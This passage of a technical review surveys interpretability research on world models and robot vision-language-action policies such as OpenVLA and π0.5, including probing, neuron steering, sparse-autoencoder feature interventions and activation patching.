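Friction in the puck example is a fixed property of the environment that the model ignores. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation to test for exactly this. In PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. For each property $\theta$, they ask whether a linear probe can read it from the latent state and whether the model's forecasts depend on it as the real outcomes do. They measure dependence with the ratio

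$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y \mid \theta}}{\beta_{y \mid \theta}} ,$$

where $\beta_{\hat y\mid\theta}$ is the change in a forecast, such as how far the object slides, per unit of $\theta$, and $\beta_{y\mid\theta}$ is the change in the true outcome, with the starting situation and the other properties held fixed. If an extra unit of drag shortens the real slide by 2 centimetres and the predicted one by 0.5, $S$ is 0.25. The model without friction would score 0.

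The probe and forecast tests disagreed in both directions. During contact with the finger, a probe recovered drag with an $R^2$ of only 0.12, while a network trained directly on the raw observations reached 0.41. Yet the model's forecasts of free slides shortened with drag at almost the true rate ($S = 1.04$). Part of this mismatch comes from when the probe was applied, because drag could be recovered much more accurately during free slides, though still less accurately than from the raw observations. The reverse case is clearer. When Tan and colleagues added training targets designed to make the properties readable, a probe recovered drag almost perfectly during free slides, but the predicted slides got longer as drag increased.

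A model's prediction targets strongly affect what a probe can find. Stiffness hardly changes how an object moves, but it changes the force on the finger. Probing for stiffness gave an $R^2$ of −0.01 in a model that received touch readings without having to predict them, and 0.43 in one that had to predict touch without receiving it. On recordings from a real robot, a probe recovered force with an $R^2$ of 0.91 from an untrained network that received force as input. After training to predict only visual features, the $R^2$ was −0.16, and with force among the targets it was 0.88.

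For control, a world model's forecast has to change correctly when the action changes. Tan and colleagues froze one model and trained new prediction heads on it. A head trained with the usual objective, predicting future latent states, had an error of 0.34 for the effect of a push, where 1 is the error from predicting no effect. A head trained directly on the difference between pushing and not pushing had an error of 0.19, so the frozen model contained information about the push's effect that the first head had not used.

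In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied models that predict motion without taking actions, and suppressed the directions their probes relied on. Suppressing contact-related directions specifically harmed predictions of collisions. For directions related to hidden objects, the comparison with control directions gave mixed results.

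### Recovering dynamics from values

If an agent acts well while its explicit dynamics model is poor, it may hold knowledge of the environment elsewhere. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest the policy and the value network. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how to extract it from the values. $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. It should satisfy

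$$Q_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s,a)}\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big] ,$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, $r_g$ is the reward and $V_g$ the expected total from $s'$ onwards. Ordinary learning adjusts $Q$ to fit the environment. Their method, *P-learning*, keeps $Q$ fixed and adjusts a model of $P$ until the equation holds. One goal can leave the answer open, because two next states equally far from the goal may have the same value, but a goal in another place can separate them.

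In Reacher, four goals were enough to extract the dynamics with an error of 0.00012, even though the agent's values had a normalised error of 0.57. A policy trained entirely inside the extracted model performed close to optimally on new goals, including reaching a given velocity, although the agent had trained only on positions. The method needs the agent's values, policy and reward function, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large environments.

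### What behaviour alone reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for a sufficiently general agent, one can recover the dynamics without looking inside at all. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from one another, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must follow a deterministic policy and accept goals made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, including goals of the form "either this sequence or that one". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

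$$\lvert \hat P - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 if $n = 11$ and 0.07 if $n = 101$. One can also estimate the environment's transition probabilities from a less reliable agent if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3, and the gate closes again each time. The agent must step left or right, then pull the lever ten times. It succeeds if it steps left and the gate opens at most $k$ times, or if it steps right and the gate opens more than $k$ times. The chance of at most two openings is 38 percent, and the chance of at most three is 65 percent, so an optimal agent steps right when $k = 2$ and left when $k = 3$. The switch at three out of ten gives the estimate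 0.3, and we only need to observe the agent's first step to find it.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transitions with low average error, even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. They also prove that many-step goals are essential, because an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

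The theorem is consistent with the poor rollouts of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Those agents each trained on one task rather than a wide range of goals, and the theorem locates the knowledge in the policy as a whole, not in a component labelled "dynamics". It also doesn't prove that the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that can't observe the full state. The second extension depends on goals that still refer to the true states, so an agent may succeed without being able to tell that it has. After its first step, the agent can also move at random, since nothing limits the time it takes. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would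 not need to know the underlying world.

What the procedure recovers also depends on how we define competence. If the agent succeeds nearly as often as possible in the real environment, the procedure recovers the real dynamics from its choices. Richens and colleagues show that if we instead assume the agent acts well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An auditor can't tell which of the two she has recovered without separate evidence of how well the agent performs.

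## OpenVLA and π0-FAST: reading a robot policy in its inherited vocabulary

The robot policies OpenVLA and π0-FAST both output actions as tokens. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that has no action expert and encodes movements as FAST tokens. Unlike the world models above, both policies keep most of the vocabulary of the models they were built from, so a researcher can still project an internal vector onto words. Researchers disagree about whether those words carry any information about what the robot will do.

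### Naming neurons by the tokens they promote

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, project the network's weights rather than its activations. The MLP in each transformer layer, also called the feed-forward layer, computes a list of numbers $m_i$ from its input $x$ and uses them to weight a fixed set of vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

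Each number and its vector make up one *neuron*. The activation $m_i$ changes with every input, while the *value vector* $v_i$ is fixed after training. Because the sum goes into the residual stream, $v_i$ has the same format as the final activation, and $W_U v_i$ scores every token in the vocabulary. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the highest-scoring tokens.

This relies on the same premise as the logit lens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of language-model interpretability, explains that premise: the matrix that decodes the last layer can also decode earlier ones. The method is attractive for robotics because it needs no data, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs many activations and public robot datasets are small.

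To test whether robot training erases the word patterns in a model's value vectors, Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is built on. They drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of both models and looked at the top 30 tokens for each vector. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of those tokens fitted a common pattern. Patterns turned up about as often in π0-FAST as in PaliGemma. One vector in π0-FAST promoted *tough*, *strength* and *strongest*, and another promoted Spanish given names. Some patterns were shallow, such as words with the same first letters, and some vectors had no pattern.

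The criterion is lenient, since it allows 26 of the 30 tokens to be unrelated. Applying it to random directions would show how many patterns people find by chance.

Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top-token lists at every layer of both OpenVLA and π0-FAST, and they were most common in the last layer. In OpenVLA, 256 of 32,000 tokens are action tokens, so an even spread would give 0.8 percent. Häon and colleagues conclude that the models don't switch from processing the task to computing control at a particular depth.

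### Turning up "slow" and "fast"

To steer a policy, Häon and colleagues choose a group $S$ of neurons with related top tokens and set all their activations to a fixed value $\alpha$. This adds

$$\sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - m_i)\, v_i$$

to the layer's output at every step.

They first tried this with OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons by hand for "fast" and "slow" and varied $\alpha$ from 2 to 20. With the fast groups, the gripper moved 27.73 percent further on average than with the slow ones, and 148.54 percent further in the most extreme configuration. Effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so the label made almost no difference in some comparisons and a very large difference in others. The 27.73 percent compares the two groups with each other, so we can't tell from it whether "fast" sped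 the robot up or "slow" slowed it down.

An algorithm chose the neurons for "up" by the similarity of their top tokens. Neurons from the second half of the network produced a mean displacement of 0.086, compared with 0.007 for those from the first half and 0.098 for those from all layers.

The second set of tests used π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, which the instructions never mentioned. In one task, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket along a low, medium or high path. In the other, it carried a toy seal to a plate at a slow, medium or fast pace. For each steering direction, they selected six value vectors by searching the vectors' top tokens for keywords, and set $\alpha$ to 10. The keywords for "slow" included *safe*, and three of the six vectors selected are about safety.

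Over ten runs per condition, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons left the arm close to its usual behaviour. Häon and colleagues suggest this may be because the policy already treats its default as high and fast. Random vectors changed little, and adding words to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering.

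Both controls were weak. The random condition used the same set of six vectors throughout, so it can't show how much random sets differ from each other. The changed prompts had stray words in front of the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket", which resembles nothing in the fine-tuning data. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unsteered actions, while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done. The result shows that "slow" shrinks the next proposed movement, but not whether a slowed arm would still deliver the seal.

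### Weaker results in later tests

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used neurons labelled with words to raise OpenVLA's gripper. They searched for neurons matching *up*, *down*, *left*, *right*, *forward* and *backward*, manually discarded those with mixed meanings, and kept ten. The table gives mean gripper height in metres and the success rate on four sets of LIBERO tasks.

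| Tasks | Height, unsteered | Height, $\alpha=10$ | Height, $\alpha=20$ | Success, unsteered | Success, $\alpha=10$ | Success, $\alpha=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.723 | 58% | 51% | 10% |
| Goal | 1.056 | 1.057 | 1.041 | 77.5% | 77% | 41% |
| Object | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.203 | 72% | 73% | 33.5% |
| Spatial | 1.068 | 1.073 | 1.058 | 78% | 84% | 25% |

At strength 10, steering changed the height very little. At strength 20, the robot failed most of its tasks, and its mean height fell in all four sets, although the steering was meant to raise it. Mean height includes the time the gripper spends near the table, so the researchers also measured how much the arm exceeded a threshold height over the run. At strength 20, this measure rose in two sets and fell in the other two. When they steered for speed at the same strength, average success dropped to about 2 percent.

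Babu and colleagues address this with a controller that adjusts the activations during the run. It kept success near or above the unsteered level, but mean height stayed within 3 centimetres of its original value, so much of the benefit may come from steering less. The experiment also isn't a clean test of the label "up", because the search words included its opposite.

They suggest that speed in particular should cause trouble because the policy computes each action from the current observation alone, while speed depends on how the movement develops over time. This is only partly convincing, because OpenVLA outputs a displacement for each step, and at a fixed control rate the size of that displacement sets the speed.

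Jin and colleagues tried value-vector steering on a real robot and found no reliable effect. Their policy was a fine-tuned π0.5 that had to approach red or yellow chips. They kept the instruction fixed at "Approach the chips" and amplified six value vectors for one colour, which they had identified using seed words such as *crimson* and *scarlet* or *golden* and *amber*. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the prompt worked better than steering, the reverse of what Häon and colleagues had found.

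The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Häon and colleagues changed how the arm moved, whereas Jin and colleagues tried to change which object it approached. π0-FAST also produces its actions through the vocabulary, while π0.5 uses an action expert.

### Does the logit lens transfer?

Jin and colleagues argue that the logit lens doesn't transfer to robot policies, because actions belong to a control space rather than the language vocabulary. This is hard to dispute for the action expert. In π0.5, the expert's activations have 1,024 numbers and PaliGemma's have 2,048, so an expert activation can't be multiplied by PaliGemma's output matrix.

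The backbone does have a vocabulary, but its words may be left over from pretraining. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* matched the neurons of π0.5's backbone to a list of words relevant to robots, grouped into five categories. In the last layer, 40.3 percent of the 16,384 neurons matched motion verbs such as *pick* and *push*, up from 25.8 percent in the first. The paper interprets this as a progression from what the model sees to what it should do. Yet almost 97 percent of the last layer's neurons matched one of the five categories, which suggests that nearly any neuron will match something on such a list.

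Jin and colleagues report that when π0.5 produces an action, it discards the final output of the backbone's last layer, because the expert uses only information computed before that point. The MLP neurons in that layer therefore can't influence the expert's movements, whatever words they promote, which makes the interpretation even more doubtful. Attributing the rise in motion verbs to robot training would also require the same counts for the original PaliGemma.

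Leftover words can still have an effect if the rest of the network responds to them. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) studies DualVLN, a navigation policy whose vision-language model outputs symbols such as arrows and passes information to a separate diffusion model that generates the movements. Neurons promoting the words *forward*, *left* and *right* remained after navigation training. Turning up the "forward" neurons and suppressing the "turn" neurons raised forward movements by 3.2 percent and lowered left turns by 19.3 percent, but lowered right turns by only 0.8 percent. Favouring "left" over "right" raised left turns by 7.8 percent and lowered right turns by 3.0 percent. All the changes were in the expected direction, but each experiment covered only five episodes. If the effect holds up, an action generator without a vocabulary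 can still depend on earlier neurons that promote words.

OpenVLA and π0-FAST have words and actions in one output matrix, so here the projection is at least well defined. It still doesn't follow that a neuron's word describes its effect. If $w_a$ is the output row for action token $a$, raising neuron $i$ from $m_i$ to $\alpha$ directly changes that token's score by

$$(\alpha - m_i)\, w_a^\top v_i ,$$

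leaving aside the normalisation. The row for the word *fast* appears nowhere in this expression.

Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and the output rows are (3, 0) for *fast*, (1, 1) for a long movement and (1, −1) for a short one. A neuron with the value vector (1, 0.2) gives *fast* a score of 3, the long movement 1.2 and the short one 0.8. Raising the neuron's activation by 10 multiplies the odds of the long movement over the short one by about 55. A neuron with the value vector (1, −0.2) also gives *fast* a score of 3, so it gets the same label, but raising its activation by 10 shifts the odds towards the short movement by the same factor. The word predicts the effect only if robot training has aligned the word and the movement in the value vector, or if later layers translate the concept into a movement.

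Some of the steering vectors mix word and action tokens. In OpenVLA, an action token ranks second for one of the "up" vectors, just after *up* itself. In π0-FAST, four of the top ten tokens for one of the "slow" vectors are action tokens. Steering with these neurons may therefore work by promoting particular actions directly, without the model using a concept such as slowness. Removing the part of each vector that lies along the action rows and steering again would distinguish between these explanations. Reading the action tokens would not be enough for π0-FAST, because FAST tokens are hard to interpret one by one.

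Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Nearly all the significant changes in the lists of top tokens involved action tokens, which is a little more evidence that training leaves the words largely alone. However, common words from the DROID instructions appeared 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning as before, so training does affect the words somewhat.

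Häon and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a narrower version of Jin and colleagues' claim. The vocabulary can be used to find candidate neurons in the parts of a policy inherited from a language model, and some of these neurons change how a robot moves. But it is hard to predict the direction or size of that change from the label alone. Häon and colleagues warn that a group labelled "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

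### Decoding actions instead of words

The logit lens can also be adapted by replacing the word matrix with the policy's own action readout. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, apply this *action lens* to the activations at each layer $l$ and denoising step $s$, which gives a provisional motor command $\hat a^{(s,l)}$. They then change the instruction to $q$, keep the image the same, and measure

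$$D_q^{(s,l)} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert \hat a_q^{(s,l)} - \hat a_{\text{orig}}^{(s,l)} \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $d$ averages over the action values.

Jiang and colleagues tested π0.5, another VLA called GR00T N1.7, and two policies trained to predict video as well as actions. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence generally changed the provisional commands most, naming another object in the scene changed them less, and naming an object that wasn't there changed them least. The differences mostly grew towards the later denoising steps. Like the logit lens, the method assumes that the final readout suits earlier layers. They don't treat its output as a calibrated prediction of what the robot will do. The method needs no vocabulary, but it shows only how much a command changed, not which concept changed it.

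The same experiments show that a recoverable word may reveal little about the robot's target. When the instruction named a different object in the same simulated scene, probes could identify the newly named object from the policies' activations with high accuracy, but the robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials.

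## OpenVLA and π0.5: tying internal features to events in the robot's movement

If words are an unreliable guide to what a robot policy will do, researchers can use its behaviour to interpret its features instead. They can look for features whose activity changes when the robot grasps or releases something, then alter those features and watch the robot. Jin and colleagues automated this for OpenVLA and π0.5. Their method identifies the events without using the network's internal activity, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not influence what counts as an event.

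### From the gripper's path to a ranked list of features

They ran each policy 50 times on every task in four LIBERO task sets, then trained SAEs on the activations from these closed-loop rollouts, keeping each token's activation separate.

The next step uses only the gripper's path. An algorithm picks the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. These points, called *keyframes*, tend to fall where the movement bends, for example where the arm stops descending and starts to lift. A rollout has about four keyframes, or six to seven in the longest tasks.

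Jin and colleagues then clustered similar keyframes from different rollouts of a task. The clustering used position, five camera frames around the keyframe, the gripper's state and the elapsed time, because position alone would not separate a grasp from a release at nearly the same spot. They dropped clusters that appeared in fewer than half of a task's rollouts, which left 173 recurring events for OpenVLA and 172 for π0.5. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model also gave each event a short description and a phase, such as contact or release, but the scoring did not use these labels.

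To score a feature, the method compares its activation $z$ in the five steps before and after a keyframe at time $t$ with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. Each shape $\tilde q$ has a mean of zero and a length of one, and the score is

$$s = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde q(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\Big).$$

The method uses the score for the best-fitting shape and averages the scores over rollouts and events. For example, in a window shortened to three steps, the step-up shape is about (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). A feature that goes from 0 to 2 at the keyframe, with activations (0, 2, 2), scores 1.63, while a feature that stays at 5 scores 0, although it is more active. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by average activation, either near events or over the whole task, and drew a random sample from the remaining features.

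In the last step, the intervention, Jin and colleagues multiply a chosen feature by a factor $\alpha$ and add only the resulting change, $(\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i$, to the original activation. Suppose one number in an activation is 10, the SAE reconstructs it as 9.5, and the chosen feature contributes 2 of that. Removing the feature with this edit ($\alpha=0$) gives 8, which keeps the 0.5 missing from the SAE's reconstruction. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction would lose that 0.5 and give 7.5.

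### Good reconstructions that break the policy

Jin and colleagues showed how much the unexplained part of the activations matters by replacing activations with their reconstructions, without changing any feature. The table gives the results by layer, averaged over the four task sets.

| Where the reconstruction goes | Variance explained | Success, unmodified | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
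| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

At layer 16, the SAE explains nearly all the variance in OpenVLA's activations, but the robot fails every task. Explained variance gives the most weight to whatever varies most. If an activation has a total variance of 1,000 and the choice of action depends on a component with a variance of 1, an SAE can lose all of that component and still explain 99.9 percent of the variance.

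Jin and colleagues attribute the difference between the policies to how they produce actions. OpenVLA chooses one of 256 bins for each of seven action components. If the two best bins score 5.00 and 4.98, an error of 0.03 is enough to change the choice. The second-best bin may be far from the best one, which matters because the bins are narrow and a shift to a neighbouring bin would hardly change the action. The model also generates the seven tokens in sequence, so one wrong token affects the next. The resulting action affects what the camera sees, so the error carries over into the following step.

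In failed rollouts, OpenVLA typically output movements close to zero and never recovered. When the arm barely moves, the next image is almost the same, so the policy repeats the same mistake. Errors in early layers also pass through more layers before reaching the bins, which fits the partial recovery at layer 31. In π0.5, a small activation error can produce a slightly different movement instead of a different choice.

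*Not All Features Are Created Equal* supports this explanation. In that study, SAE reconstructions also reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero at every layer except the last. With an SAE in place, OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs continuous numbers, reached 99.2 percent success. Its average over all layers and task sets was 80.1 percent, compared with 95.4 percent for the unmodified policy. OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight actions in one pass instead of generating tokens one by one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bins.

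### What averaging over tokens destroys

Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction can make a policy fail even when its outputs are continuous. π0.5's action expert processes 50 tokens at once, one for each action in the chunk. Averaging their activations leaves a single vector per time step and far less data to store. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* trained SAEs on these averages and wrote the reconstruction back into all 50 positions. π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, even though the SAEs had an $R^2$ above 0.95.

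The 50 tokens differ because the robot has to do different things during a chunk. If the first 25 hold 1 for "lower the arm" and the last 25 hold −1 for "raise it", their average is 0. An SAE can reproduce that average perfectly, but every position then receives 0 and both movements are lost.

The effect depends on the policy. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over layers.

| Policy | Unmodified | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
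|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| GR00T N1.5, action module | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |

SmolVLA's insensitivity to averaging is weaker evidence than it looks because, for technical reasons, the researchers could replace only what each MLP adds to the residual stream. The rest of the activation passed through unchanged. When they added the SAE's edit to OpenVLA-OFT's original activations instead of overwriting them, the collapse from averaging largely disappeared, and success at one layer rose from 0 to 73.3 percent. They did not try this with π0.5.

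The number of active features also matters. In two layers of π0.5's expert, the average success rate was about 45 percent for per-token SAEs with 32 active features and about 85 percent for those with 128, practically the same as without an SAE. Closed-loop tests like these take a lot of resources, but without them a researcher can't tell whether a dictionary contains what the robot needs to act.

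### Suppressing the selected features

Jin and colleagues intervened on layer 31 of OpenVLA because it was the only tested layer where the policy still partly worked after reconstruction. They set one feature at a time to zero for a whole rollout. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the top five features of each ranking for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5. Ranges cover four layers.

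| Where | Unmodified | Changes at events | Most active over the task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

Only the OpenVLA results support the idea that timing identifies important features better than overall activity does. In that model, three features account for nearly all of the drop. In π0.5's expert, removing almost any highly active feature stops the robot from completing its tasks, so the event-based ranking has no advantage. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports milder effects from removing features chosen for their association with concepts such as "open" or "bowl". Removing one such feature from π0.5 had no effect in 54 percent of cases.

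Removing any single feature from the backbone does little harm, but removing many can. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random features at the first layer, the success rate fell to between 8 and 77 percent, depending on the task set. Removing 16 random features at layer 16 had almost no effect. The expert uses the backbone's activations layer by layer, so a late edit affects less of the expert.

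Jin and colleagues suppressed features on the task where they had found the event and on a different task, and success fell by similar amounts. In OpenVLA, it fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In π0.5's expert, under partial suppression, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9. The drop in success therefore doesn't show that a feature is specific to the event used to select it. The features probably serve movements that many tasks share, such as reaching or lifting.

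Suppressing a feature throughout a rollout also exaggerates its role at any one moment. On tasks that π0.5 otherwise completed, suppressing a selected expert feature from start to finish reduced the success rate to 16.7 percent. The rate was 71.1 percent when the feature was suppressed only in the last 30 steps before completion, and 58.3 percent when it was suppressed only in an earlier 30-step stretch where it was very active. Suppressing a random feature in the last 30 steps resulted in a 91.7 percent success rate.

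Jin and colleagues also tested whether the SAE's directions affect behavior more than other directions do. They reduced a selected feature to 60 percent of its strength and, for comparison, moved the activations equally far along other directions. In π0.5's expert, success fell from 99 percent to 77.0 percent with the SAE feature, 79.5 with a direction from principal component analysis (PCA) and 89.0 with a random direction. The SAE feature therefore had a clearly larger effect than the random direction, but only a slightly larger one than the PCA direction. In OpenVLA, none of these weaker edits had a measurable effect.

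The set of event features also changes with the SAE's random start. When Jin and colleagues retrained the SAEs, at most two of the top five features matched between any two runs. But suppressing the top features of each new SAE for π0.5's expert still cut success by 67 to 89 points.

### Changes that a success rate does not record

A robot can complete a task in many ways, so its success rate can miss changes in how it moves. In OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues compared the gripper's path with and without certain features suppressed, on runs where the robot succeeded both times. Suppressing event-related features shifted the path by 4.47 centimetres on average, compared with 1.84 for random features.

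Success also changes abruptly with the strength of an edit. As Jin and colleagues reduced a feature in π0.5's expert, the robot went from normal performance to complete failure within a narrow range of $\alpha$. To see finer changes, they measured how high the robot lifted a bowl before putting it down. Amplifying one feature by 50% raised the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher than usual, and in another task a different feature added 7.2 centimetres, with every trial successful. But the first feature came from the random sample, not from the event-based ranking.

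Further tests with other SAEs gave smaller effects. Amplifying a feature selected for its event score made the robot lift a bowl 0.9 centimetres higher than it did without the edit. Amplifying a feature selected in a milk carton task increased the height no more than amplifying a random feature did. With an unrelated instruction, amplifying the bowl feature made the robot lift the bowl 4.1 centimetres less than it did without the edit. At best, the feature adjusted a movement the policy was already making.

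The real-robot study used the same fine-tuned π0.5 and red and yellow chips as the test in which neurons chosen by colour words had no reliable effect. This time the instruction named a colour, and Jin and colleagues scaled SAE features in the action expert. At the expert's last layer, stronger suppression left the gripper farther from the chips it was supposed to approach. Results from earlier layers were noisier. The edits weakened the robot's response to the instruction but did not reliably control which colour it approached. Jin and colleagues kept the edits small because strong ones had made the arm unstable in simulation and could have endangered people nearby.

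### Labelling features by watching video

The event-based scores rank features but don't show what they encode. The vision-language model describes the events, not the features, so a feature that changes at "releasing the bowl" might encode the open gripper, the bowl's position or the end of the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) start from the features instead. They plot each feature's activity beside the camera frames of a rollout, look for bursts that coincide with something visible, and check whether the pattern recurs in other episodes. They judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features from π0.5 and OpenVLA (79 percent) to be interpretable.

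Many of these features are interpretable only in that each belongs to one recognisable scene. To separate them from general features at scale, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand for each training dataset and fitted a classifier to four statistics: the share of episodes in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how strongly, and for how long. In layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, the classifier classified 32 of 2,044 features as general after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 104 of 2,046 after fine-tuning on DROID, which has far more varied scenes. These counts are probably too low. For example, one feature was active in 73 percent of LIBERO episodes, apparently when the arm was in its starting position, but it was classified as memorised because it switched on only once per episode.

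A feature's label from video can be used to predict a specific change in the robot's behavior, and checking that prediction is a better test of the feature's meaning than measuring a fall in success. One feature was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. When Swann and colleagues added its direction to the activations, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried something. Adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Swann and colleagues tested each feature on three simulated tasks, and both had the effects their labels suggested. Many other features with equally clear labels had weak or unpredictable effects.

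Jin and colleagues multiply a feature's current activation, so their edit can't activate an inactive feature. Swann and colleagues instead add the same vector to every token at every step, whether or not the feature is active, so their edit can impose a behaviour at the wrong time.

Jin and colleagues object that labelling each feature by video takes effort, and that a feature appearing alongside an event doesn't mean it causes the event. Steering tests answer the second objection for the features that pass. Another weakness is that most of the video-labelled features come from SAEs trained on averaged tokens. Swann and colleagues consider the time step, which spans many tokens, the natural unit for robot data. But in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replacing activations at layer 5 of π0.5's backbone with reconstructions from averaged tokens reduced success to zero. Swann and colleagues'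 robot keeps working because they add directions to the activation instead of replacing it, but an SAE trained on averaged tokens still can't show which part of the image or which word a feature responds to.

An advantage of watching video is that a person can notice events that don't change the gripper's path. If an object slips from the gripper while the arm keeps moving, or the robot uses the same motion to pick up the wrong one of two objects, the keyframes stay the same. In one DROID episode where a robot had to move eight bottles, a feature labelled by Swann and colleagues switched on 16 times, each time as a bottle entered the wrist camera's view or the target plate became visible. An object can come into view in the middle of a straight movement, where Jin and colleagues' method places no keyframe. Jin and colleagues suggest using object motion, contact and force to find more events,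 but have not yet tried it.

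## π0.5 and other robot policies: replaying one task's activations during another

Researchers have to supply the labels when they name a robot policy's features by words or events. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) try a method that needs no labels. They record a policy's activations during task A, insert them while the same policy receives the scene for task B, and watch what the robot does. If the activations encode a task, such as putting the soup in the basket, the robot should look for the soup in the new scene. If they encode a path, it should repeat task A's path regardless of where the soup is.

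This is patching extended to a whole rollout. At every time step $t$ and each chosen layer $\ell$, the researchers overwrite the activations of the task B run:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

In π0.5, they overwrote all 50 action positions in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, numbered from 0).

### Counting overrides

To decide which task the robot is performing, Grant and colleagues compare its action $a_t$ with the actions from ordinary runs of both tasks:

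$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

An action with a cosine of 0.95 to task A's action and 0.20 to task B's has a difference of 0.75 and counts as an override. With cosines of 0.50 and 0.47, the difference is only 0.03. The main measure ignores such near-ties, with a threshold of 0.05:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big]$$

Ignoring near-ties can greatly change the override rate. If 60 of 100 steps are near-ties and 39 of the remaining 40 favour task A, the override rate is 97.5 percent, although only 39 percent of all steps clearly favour task A. The paper therefore also reports a rate that includes every step and counts any positive difference. The table gives percentages.

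| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B | Override without near-ties | Override with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

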